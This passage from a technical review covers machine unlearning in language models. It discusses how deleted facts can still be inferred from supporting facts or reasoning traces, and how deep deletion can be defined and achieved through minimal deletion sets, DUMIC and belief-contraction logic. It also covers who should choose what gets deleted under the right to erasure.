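| Llama-3 8B | NegGrad+ | 0.433 | 0.324 | 99% |
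| Qwen2.5 7B | NegGrad+ | 0.702 | 0.534 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Gradient ascent | 0.474 | 0.289 | 93% |

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the model to disfavour the unwanted answers, and NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the unwanted facts with ordinary training on others. In these runs, 15% to 39% of the apparent deletion disappeared once the judge could use the supporting facts, which is enough to matter, though most of the deletion remained.

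One of the leaks concerned the architecture firm B+H and Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. After unlearning, the model was no longer confident that the firm had created the complex, and the entropy for that triple had risen from 0.252 to 1.127. But the model still gave a high probability to two related triples, that B+H is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. Their entropies, 0.512 and 0.441, imply a probability of at least 88% for "Yes" on each. Together, the two triples make it plausible but not certain that B+H created the complex, since a firm can be known for its work with a property company without having designed every building the company owns. Wei and colleagues use a graded rating for this reason, because a fixed logical rule would have to count the inference as either valid or invalid.

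The procedure gives the questioner a considerable advantage, because it proposes candidate triples and the model only has to confirm them. Someone without a knowledge base would have to think of Brookfield Office Properties first. No such database covers a private person like Ana, but a neighbour or a former employee could supply the candidates from memory. Some of the leak also came from facts the model was unsure about, since deletion looked more successful when Wei and colleagues raised the confidence that a triple needed to enter the graph.

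### When the model makes the connection itself

*UIPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient called John. A model that has unlearned his diabetes may still know that he needs regular insulin and that insulin is a standard treatment for diabetes. To test whether a model uses such facts, the researchers had GPT-4 invent 12 people with ten private attributes each. For each attribute, GPT-4 wrote one question-and-answer pair that stated it and another from which it could be inferred by common sense.

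They then fine-tuned copies of Llama-2 7B and unlearned with gradient ascent. One copy learned both the direct statements and the related facts, then unlearned only the direct statements. A second copy learned and unlearned only the direct statements. The first copy kept more of the deleted answers than the second and also lost more of its general ability. A third copy learned and unlearned both sets, and it forgot the direct statements much better than the first copy, with a similar loss of other abilities.

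Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the first copy rebuilt the answers from the related facts. The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which learning about John's insulin strengthens the memory of his diabetes and the model infers nothing when someone asks. The third copy had twice as many examples to unlearn in each round, so it may have forgotten more because it had more training. Adding a copy trained on unrelated facts about John, such as his shoe size, would help separate these possibilities.

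Nobody can list every related fact in a model trained on much of the web, so UIPE does without a list. It relies on the observation that the gradients for related facts point in similar directions, which means that unlearning one fact partly unlearns the others. If $\theta_0$ is the original set of weights and $v$ is the change that unlearning made, UIPE pushes further in the same direction:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + (1 + \alpha)\,v$$

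On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, this improved four gradient-based methods when the request covered 1% of the data. At 10%, three of the methods improved slightly and the fourth did not improve. Under plain gradient ascent, a large $\alpha$ eventually made forgetting worse again. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the larger step also damages knowledge barely related to the target.

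The benchmark in *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) asks about a deleted fact in four other ways. Suppose a model has unlearned that Ana sold the corner bakery to Delmar Foods. Someone could still reword the question (which company took over Ana's shop?), replace the subject (who bought the bakery from Carla's cousin?), reverse the relation (whose bakery did Delmar Foods acquire?), or ask a question one step further on (in which country does the buyer of Ana's bakery have its head office?). Most methods in the benchmark struggled with questions that were logically related to the deleted one. The paper's own method, PERMU, lowers the probability of the right answer and of related words together. Its largest reported gain on these harder questions was modest, raising the benchmark's summary ratio from 0.85 to 0.92.

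Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, found that the type of inference matters as well as the number of steps. They built questions in six logical forms, using facts from MQuAKE and the Harry Potter books. One question combined the facts that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France and that France is in Europe by asking on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France. Another language model broke each question into its parts to check that it needed both facts.

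The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that Llama-3.1 8B lost on four kinds of question, so higher numbers mean more forgetting. A task vector is the weight change from fine-tuning the model on the unwanted facts, and the method subtracts it from the model.

| Method | Direct question | Chain of facts | Elimination of alternatives | Reasoning back from a false consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
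| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |

Earlier unlearning benchmarks mostly asked direct questions, and their multi-step questions were mainly chains. Here, chained questions were not reliably harder to forget than direct ones. Questions that require eliminating alternatives kept about two-thirds of their accuracy under the first three methods but very little under RMU. Some of the remaining accuracy may have little to do with memory, since a question that rules out wrong answers partly reveals the right one. An answer to a chained question may also reveal only part of the deleted fact. For example, "Europe" narrows down Louis Joseph's citizenship without giving it. In a few cases, a model did better on a question type after unlearning than before, so these scores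 measure more than forgetting.

Qian and colleagues also tried to bring suppressed answers back without giving the model new information. After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1, storing the weights at lower precision restored 85.7% of the suppressed direct answers and 88.5% of those that took several steps. Unlearning changes the weights so little that rounding can cancel the change. MEMIT also makes small changes, spread over several layers, so rounding might undo its deletions too. However, the six methods in the study did not include MEMIT or anything similar.

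### When the reasoning is written down

Reasoning models write a series of steps, the reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to two such models and tested them on the WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge. They counted a trace as a leak if another model, o3-mini, judged that it added relevant knowledge, ruled out a wrong option or supported the right one. The last column of the table shows the average score on three difficult mathematics and science tests.

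| Model | Unlearning | Traces that leak | Right final answers | Reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | None | 72.5% | 61.8% | 52.7% |
| | RMU | 19.7% | 30.7% | 49.5% |
| | R²MU | 1.0% | 30.9% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | None | 86.5% | 75.7% | 65.7% |
| | RMU | 31.2% | 30.6% | 48.9% |
| | R²MU | 0.0% | 30.7% | 63.0% |

After RMU, the accuracy of final answers was not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but between a fifth and a third of the reasoning traces still contained useful information. A trace counted even if it only ruled out one wrong option. Simple measures against these leaks hardly helped. In the smaller model, 18.9% of traces still leaked information when the response started with an empty reasoning segment, and 19.6% did when words such as "wait" and "but" were penalised.

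R²MU, the paper's remedy, splits the hazardous documents into segments and has the model reason about each one. It then pushes the hidden states for that reasoning towards a random vector, as RMU does for the documents themselves. Another loss term limits changes to the hidden states for mathematical reasoning. Without this term, the smaller model scored zero on all three reasoning tests. Wang, Fan and colleagues did not test whether further training or a determined attacker could restore the reasoning traces.

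These leaks could come from memory, because RMU leaves much of the information in the weights. Maharjan and Liu (2026) come closer to testing inference in *ShadowBench*, where multiple-choice questions describe a person without giving the name and ask which other fact is true of that person. They unlearned Elon Musk from Qwen3 8B with three gradient-based methods, using 300 questions and answers about him, and tested only questions that the original model had answered correctly by naming him.

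After NPO, the overlap between the model's answers to direct questions and the correct answers fell from 0.311 to 0.112. But the model still answered 64.9% of the description questions correctly and wrote Musk's name in 92.2% of its traces. The other two methods are weaker evidence of a gap between the two kinds of question, since they barely reduced the overlap on direct questions (to 0.272 and 0.282). Llama-3 8B mostly stopped naming Musk, but it also gave wrong answers to about half or more of the questions about neighbouring people and companies.

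Maharjan and Liu repeated the test with NPO on other people. For popular subjects, the name appeared in more than 74% of the traces. For obscure ones it never appeared, yet the model chose the right fact in 60% to 90% of cases. Searching the traces for a deleted name would therefore find nothing for the people who most resemble a private individual asking for erasure.

Naming the subject seems to help the model reach the answer. Maharjan and Liu told Qwen3 not to mention the subject's name while reasoning about 50 questions it had previously answered correctly, and its accuracy fell to 63%. Some of that drop may have come from the odd instruction itself, or from ordinary variation, since the model could miss some of these questions on a second attempt anyway.

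Later work extends the goal of unlearning to reasoning traces. *REDaCT* (2026) defines unlearning for reasoning models as removing the influence of the unwanted data from both traces and answers, including any indirect reconstruction. In *CiPO* (2026), a language model rates from 0 to 1 how far a trace "retains, reconstructs, or hints at" the forgotten answer. This single rating can't distinguish an answer the unlearned model remembered from one it derived.

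*Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) warns that such measurements can be confounded. In one run, suppressing the reasoning trace raised final-answer accuracy to the maximum. Hiding a model's reasoning is therefore no substitute for deleting a fact, and may make the fact easier to recover.

### Where a closed-form deletion would leak

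Wei and colleagues, Qian and colleagues, Maharjan and Liu, and the UIPE and R²MU papers did not test closed-form deletion. PERMU also works by training. For locate-and-edit methods, the closest evidence comes from inserting facts.

Two insertion benchmarks, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, test whether an edit reaches the facts that follow from it. If an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should also place it in Italy. According to Wei and colleagues' summary of the editing research, a change to an isolated fact often doesn't spread through the model's wider reasoning. The low portability scores that He and colleagues reported for AlphaEdit are consistent with this.

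When a fact is deleted, the same weakness would leave its consequences in place. Suppose an editor deletes the fact that Louis Joseph was a French citizen. If the model works out his continent from his country each time, the deletion should disturb both answers. If it learned the continent separately, that answer survives and helps someone guess the country. Low scores on insertion tests don't show which case is more common, because a model that is bad at two-step questions would also fail them, and that failure would not leak the deleted fact.

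Mount Fuji is a different case, because the deleted fact follows from the facts that remain. The algebra predicts that deleting (Mount Fuji, is, a volcano) with MEMIT changes the layer's output for the key at "Fuji". The model's knowledge of the summit crater depends on the same key, so the edit may damage it by accident. The fact that volcanic activity forms craters has its key at "craters", so the edit should leave it nearly untouched unless the two keys overlap.

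The edit could therefore suppress "crater" too and break one link in the inference, but this would happen by chance, because the search for the new value only looks for a vector that suppresses "volcano".

More careful editing would be less likely to block the inference by accidentally damaging a premise. AlphaEdit's projection protects the keys in its sample, and if "craters" is among them, it protects a premise of the deleted fact. Taking keys from the end of the prompt, as in LaW, would separate the crater from the volcano and so spare both premises. Wei and colleagues saw a related trade-off with gradient-based methods. When unlearning did more damage to neighbouring facts, it usually damaged the supporting facts too, and the gap between the two deletion scores narrowed. An editor who wants to prevent the inference has to choose which premise to give up, and general facts about craters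 or insulin are poor choices because so much else depends on them.

Written reasoning might make a closed-form deletion more effective. A question about "the owner of the corner bakery" doesn't produce the key for Ana's name, but if the model first writes "that would be Ana" in its trace, her name produces the key, which could then retrieve the edited output. The deletion would still fail if the model went straight from the description to the fact, as Qwen3 may have done for obscure people. Testing this would require a reasoning model edited with MEMIT or AlphaEdit and questions like those in ShadowBench.

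Questions that start from the object are harder to block if each direction of a fact needs its own edit, as it did for insertions about the Space Needle. After a deletion keyed to "Fuji", the model can still complete "The highest volcano in Japan is" with "Mount Fuji", because the prompt doesn't contain the edited key. An editor could add a second deletion keyed to the object, but many people usually share the object of a personal fact. Removing James Gobbo as an answer about Toorak means editing the key for Toorak, which the model also uses for its other residents and everything else it knows about the suburb.

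## Which other facts would have to go too?

To keep anyone from working out a deleted fact, an editor must also remove at least one fact from every combination that implies it. There are usually several ways to choose these facts, and many of the candidates are about other people. The most developed method so far removed about 235 facts to delete 100. It left both test models usable, but on one of them it blocked far fewer of the ways to recover the deleted facts. Nobody appears to have tried this with a closed-form update.

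### Deductive closure and deep deletion

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turn this requirement into a definition. They represent a model's knowledge as a set of triples, $K$, and add a set of rules, $R$, such as

$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y)$$

By this rule, Y is X's child if X's husband is also Y's father. The deductive closure of $K$, written $\Omega(K, R)$, contains $K$ and everything the rules derive from it, including facts that take several steps. If a method removes the set of facts $U$ in order to delete the fact $k$, the deletion is deep when

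$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$$

It is superficial when the model has lost $k$ but the rules can still rebuild it.

Their example is an invented family, and the fact to delete is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model has also learned that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. The deleted fact follows from these two by the rule above, so one of them has to be deleted as well.

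The rule can fail in a real family, since Wyatt might be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. Whether a fact counts as deeply deleted depends on the chosen rules. With too few rules, a fact can pass the deletion test even though a person could easily guess it. If the rules are too loose, the editor removes facts that never supported the target.

### Finding a minimal deletion set

A deletion set is minimal if putting back any of its facts would make the target derivable again. Suppose the model knows four facts about the family:

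- T, the target: (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross)
- F: (Wyatt Ross, father, Xavier Ross)
- H: (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross)
- W: (Xavier Ross, wife, Camila Flores)

Suppose also that a second rule derives H from W. Then {T, F} and {T, H, W} are both minimal deletion sets. The first works because, without F, nothing connects the marriage to Wyatt. If F stays, H and W must both be deleted, because H can be derived from W. The second set is larger but still minimal, because restoring any of its three facts would make T derivable again.

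Wu and colleagues find such sets with a procedure that makes random choices:

1. Put the target in the deletion set and on a list of facts to process.
2. Take a fact off the list and find every combination of facts from which the rules derive it.
3. For each combination that has no member in the deletion set yet, pick one member at random. Add it to both the deletion set and the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.
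5. Go through the deletion set in random order and put back every fact whose return does not make the target derivable. Repeat until nothing more can go back.

In the example, T follows only from F and H together. If the procedure picks F, it removes {T, F}. If it picks H, it must also remove W, which implies H, so it removes {T, H, W}. After step 4, the rules cannot rebuild any removed fact, because every combination that implies one is missing at least one member. Step 5 is necessary because a later pick can make an earlier one unnecessary. If the target follows from $a$ and $b$ together, and also from $b$ and $c$ together, the procedure may remove $a$ first and then $b$, although removing $b$ alone would have been enough.

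Running the procedure many times produces a collection of minimal sets, but it may miss some, because their number can grow exponentially. If ten separate pairs of facts each implied the target, there would be 1,024 ways to take one fact from each pair, and with twenty pairs there would be over a million. Wu and colleagues note that finding the minimal set closest to a given deletion is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm avoids such growth in the worst case. The task resembles the hitting-set problem, which requires choosing at least one item from every group. *An Algorithmic Study of Kernel Contraction in EL* uses a hitting-set approach to the same kind of search in a logic for knowledge bases. The problem is worse in richer logics. *Effective AGM Belief Contraction* (2024) shows that removing a statement can be uncomputable in any logic with infinitely many non-equivalent statements.

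### One fact from an invented family

To test existing methods, Wu and colleagues built EDU-RELAT, a data set about 100 fictitious people over four generations. It has 400 family facts, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 rules for family relations. They had first looked at real knowledge bases but found them too incomplete. For example, some recorded one country as the neighbour of a second but not the reverse.

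They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Phi-1.5, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B on these facts. They then tried to delete each of 55 family facts separately with four gradient-based methods: gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and Who's Harry Potter. Who's Harry Potter compares the model with a copy overtrained on the unwanted fact and lowers the probability of words that the copy makes more likely. None of the methods received the supporting facts, so the experiment tested whether deleting one fact more aggressively would also remove the facts that support it.

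Two scores measure the result. If $U$ is the set of facts that the method removed, and $U^*$ is a minimal deletion set, then

$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{|(K \setminus U^*) \setminus U|}{|K \setminus U^*|}$$

Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, calculated for whichever minimal set it came closest to removing. Accuracy is the share of all facts outside that set that the model kept. In the example, a method that removed T and H would have removed half of {T, F} and two-thirds of {T, H, W}, so its recall would be two-thirds. Its accuracy would be 1, because F survived. But the deletion would have failed, because H could still be deduced from W, and T from H and F.

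The same holds for any recall below 1, because a removal that blocks every derivation must contain a whole minimal set. Wu and colleagues nevertheless use a lenient recall threshold of 0.8. The table shows the average accuracy once a method had reached that threshold.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
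| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

Even in the best result, the model lost 23% of its other facts, or about 160, to delete one, and that fact could usually still be derived. When Wu and colleagues required an accuracy of at least 0.8 instead, no method reached a recall of 0.8. Superficial deletion was much easier, since gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little damage.

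The models lost mostly family facts. With gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family ones. The larger models did better overall. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a better grasp of how facts connect, but they did not test that explanation.

For more than half of the facts in the data set, Wu and colleagues' procedure found between 6 and 17 minimal sets of facts to delete, and deleting a single fact deeply could require removing more than ten. A method that searches these sets for the one that removes the least other knowledge should therefore do better than a method that trains harder on the target and removes the right neighbouring facts only by chance.

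### Searching, selecting and severing

Wang, Niu and colleagues (September 2026) propose a method of this kind, DUMIC, in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. It lists supporting facts and passes the list to an ordinary deletion method. In their example, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings follows from the facts that Arthur Weasley is Ron's father and that he is Ginny's father.

In the search stage, DUMIC asks the model for facts about the target's subject and collects the names in its answers. It reads more names out of the model's intermediate layers with a tool called the Jacobian lens. It then asks the model how each name relates to the subject and repeats the process from there until it reaches the target's object or a step limit.

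Many of the resulting paths connect the two names without implying the target, so in the selection stage another language model checks whether the facts on each path together support the target. DUMIC also drops any fact that the model cannot pick out with enough confidence in a multiple-choice question.

In its last stage, DUMIC chooses which facts to remove. It weights each supporting fact by the model's confidence in it and finds the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every path, known as a minimum cut. Suppose the path through Arthur has confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, and the path through Molly has 0.8 and 0.95. The minimum cut removes the facts with 0.7 and 0.8, for a total of 1.5. Minimum cuts are easy to compute, unlike the general problem that Wu and colleagues face, because each path is a chain from subject to object. Unlike the recursive step in Wu and colleagues' procedure,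 the cut does not check whether a removed fact follows from others, so DUMIC relies on the search to find such detours.

Wang and colleagues built a graph of 4,122 facts from the seven Harry Potter books and chose the 100 with the most supporting paths as targets. They compared deleting the targets alone, the targets with every supporting fact, and the targets with the cut. These deletions covered 100, 616 and 236 facts for Qwen3.5 27B, and 100, 639 and 232 for Gemma 4 31B.

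In the table below, "paths broken" is 1 if the model gets at least one fact wrong on every supporting path. Paths that survive count by how much the model's confidence in their weakest fact fell. "Neighbours" is the share of answers about nearby facts that did not change. NPO with retention adds ordinary training on facts the model should keep.

| Model and method | Targets only: paths broken | Neighbours | All supporting facts: paths broken | Neighbours | Cut: paths broken | Neighbours |
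|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.926 | 0.745 |
| Qwen, NPO with retention | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.883 | 0.891 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.552 | 0.888 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.905 |
| Gemma, NPO with retention | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

Deleting every supporting fact badly damaged Gemma, which also scored zero on a set of reasoning tasks after gradient ascent. The cut avoided this damage but left many paths at least partly intact. This may be partly because the search missed some paths. It found 1,376 valid paths for Gemma, compared with 2,794 in the reference graph, and 2,618 for Qwen, compared with 3,197.

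Deleting only the targets already broke a large share of Qwen's paths. Since the targets come from one closely connected story, some may support each other. More training also helps by itself. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen 236 training examples about the targets alone, the score with gradient ascent rose from 0.799 to 0.871, compared with 0.926 for the cut. Across the five deletion methods, the larger number of examples accounts for between a third and three-quarters of the cut's advantage. The rest seems to come from choosing the right facts, which also does more damage to neighbouring ones.

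Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, vary how strongly they train against each example instead of dividing facts into those that go and those that stay. They link training examples that share names, relations, values or meaning, or that would push the model's weights in similar directions. Training then pushes hardest against the requested examples and more gently against their neighbours, depending on how strong the links are. They use links because it is infeasible to retrain the model without each example in turn and see which removals make the target harder to recover. When they deleted whole answers about TOFU's invented authors from GPT-2 Medium, 46.8% of their probes still recovered the target, 46 percentage points fewer than when they trained against the requested examples alone. The method needs the training data but no logical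 rules.

### Using the list in a closed-form update

Wang and colleagues combined DUMIC only with gradient-based methods, and Wu and colleagues mention closed-form editing but don't test it. DUMIC should fit well with a closed-form editor like MEMIT in one respect, because it outputs triples, which contain the subject, relation and object that MEMIT needs.

Supporting facts tend to share subjects, which is a problem for MEMIT. In {T, H, W}, both T and H have Camila as their subject, so MEMIT would compute one key for both and blend their changes. In {T, F}, the subjects are Camila and Wyatt, so the keys differ. An editor using MEMIT therefore has a reason to prefer {T, F} that is unrelated to how many facts it removes. The cut could account for this by penalizing facts that share a key. LaW's keys, which come from the end of the prompt, would partly avoid the problem. The list should also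 include reversed facts such as (Wyatt Ross, mother, Camila Flores), since locate-and-edit methods probably need a separate edit for each direction.

Deep deletion is much harder than deleting separate facts because the target and all its supporting facts must be deleted. After LaW, GPT-J still answered 13.9% of the Wikipedia facts it had known. If each deletion failed independently at that rate, a target and its one supporting fact would both be deleted about 74% of the time. With ten supporting facts, all eleven would be deleted about 19% of the time. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, but a method that deletes separate facts well could still do badly at deep deletion.

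Thousands of requests would lengthen the list and make the search take longer. DUMIC's search took an average of 80 seconds per target on Qwen and 158 on Gemma. At those rates, 10,000 targets would take between 9 and 18 days, whereas MEMIT needed about 7.4 hours to insert 10,000 facts into the much smaller GPT-J. If the list grew as it did in the Harry Potter test, the 40,182 facts that LaW tried to delete from GPT-J would become about 95,000. The results may also get worse as the number of targets grows. Wang and colleagues found that the average score for broken paths on Qwen fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. They suspect that the search found fewer of the paths for the additional targets.

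Overlap can also reduce the number of deletions, provided the editor considers the requests together. Suppose Camila wants the model to forget that she has three children, all with Xavier. If the editor handles each child separately and deletes T and F each time, it removes six facts. Deleting H and W once, along with T for each child, breaks all three inferences and removes only five, and the difference grows with the number of children. But {T, F} is the smaller set for each child alone, so an editor that processes requests as they arrive would probably never find the better solution. By the third request, it has already deleted F for the first two children and would have to reinsert those facts.

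Collecting deletion requests and processing them in batches would help. Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues (2025) use a grace period for this in databases, in *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies*. Each batch would still need a fresh check whenever the model learned something new, because later training could supply a missing premise for inferring a deleted fact.

### Giving up a belief

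Philosophers and logicians studied this choice long before anyone tried to delete facts from language models. In *On the logic of theory change* (1985), Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson studied contraction, which means removing a statement from a theory so that the rest no longer implies it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), their model, known as AGM, starts from the largest subsets of someone's beliefs that do not imply the unwanted statement. A selection function picks the best of these subsets, and the person keeps the beliefs that all the selected subsets share.

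AGM assumes that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Sven Ove Hansson's kernel contraction also works for a belief base, which lists only the beliefs a person holds independently and is therefore closer to Wu and colleagues' set of triples. A kernel is a set of beliefs that implies the unwanted statement, but would not if any one of them were removed. An incision function picks at least one belief to remove from every kernel. In the family example, the kernels for T are {T}, {F, H} and {F, W}, so one can remove either {T, F} or {T, H, W}, the two minimal deletion sets from before.

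At the opposite extreme, one could remove every belief that appears in any kernel. This is the same as deleting every supporting fact, which ruined Gemma.

Logic does not determine which belief to give up. Gärdenfors suggested ranking beliefs by how much they explain, so that people would give up single facts before laws of nature. DUMIC also ranks facts, but by the model's confidence. Confidence is a rough substitute for a fact's value, because a model can have high confidence in trivial facts and low confidence in important ones.

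AGM also includes a principle called Recovery, by which adding the removed statement back restores everything that went with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source then reports that she had a child, the reader should not go back to believing that she had both a son and a daughter. Recovery would be a defect in deletion, because someone who already knew that Wyatt was Camila's child could mention it to the model and get his father's name. A good test of deep deletion would put the deleted fact in the prompt and check whether the supporting facts come back.

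### Who could choose

In Camila's case, F is a fact about Wyatt and Xavier, neither of whom has made a request. H and W concern Camila, but also Xavier. If she chose to have her marriage deleted, the model would also lose some information about him. If the developer let DUMIC choose, it would delete the facts in which the model had the least confidence. Those may often be facts about the least-known person involved, so the model would lose information about that person because of someone else's request.

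*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) avoids this difficulty by assuming that people ask to delete all the data they supplied and nothing else, and that this data cannot influence other stored information unless that information is deleted too. These assumptions make its definition of deletion workable but exclude supporting facts that came from other people.

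Chakraborty and colleagues' rule for databases settles some cases without anyone's input. It requires that, after deletion, nobody can infer more about a value than they could just before it was stored. Suppose a database records that Alice's area code is 949 and later that she lives in Irvine, where the code must be 714 or 949. If she deletes the code, the city must be deleted too, because it narrows the code to two options. If the city was recorded first, it can stay. A language model keeps no record of when it learned each fact, so a developer could not apply this rule directly.

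A reference point is still useful for public facts. Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, suggest undoing only the inferences that storing the value made possible, without trying to erase what people know from elsewhere. If Camila's marriage is in a public register, removing it from the model achieves little, since anyone can look it up and combine it with F, so only deleting F would help. Public facts are generally poor choices for deletion, so deletion shifts to private facts, many of which are about other people.

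The same paper warns that the extra deletions can reveal information about the deleted fact. In its example, an employee's team and title reveal the salary band only when the band is high, so deleting them along with the salary suggests a high salary. A model that could answer every question about the Ross family except who Wyatt's parents are would also look suspicious.

None of the deletion methods above includes a step for asking the people concerned. The person making the request could reasonably decide about facts that concern only her, with consent required from anyone else whose information would be deleted. Disputes would fall to regulators and courts, which already hear cases about the exceptions to the right to erasure, as the Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* notes. The developer could run the search and present the options, but has an interest in choosing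 the one that least harms its product.

Sometimes no option will be left. A developer could shield certain facts from deletion, just as certain beliefs may not be given up in what logicians call shielded contraction. If Camila's marriage is public and Wyatt and Xavier want to keep F, a deep deletion is impossible. The developer could still make the model stop stating that Wyatt is her child, but should tell her that other people will be able to work it out.
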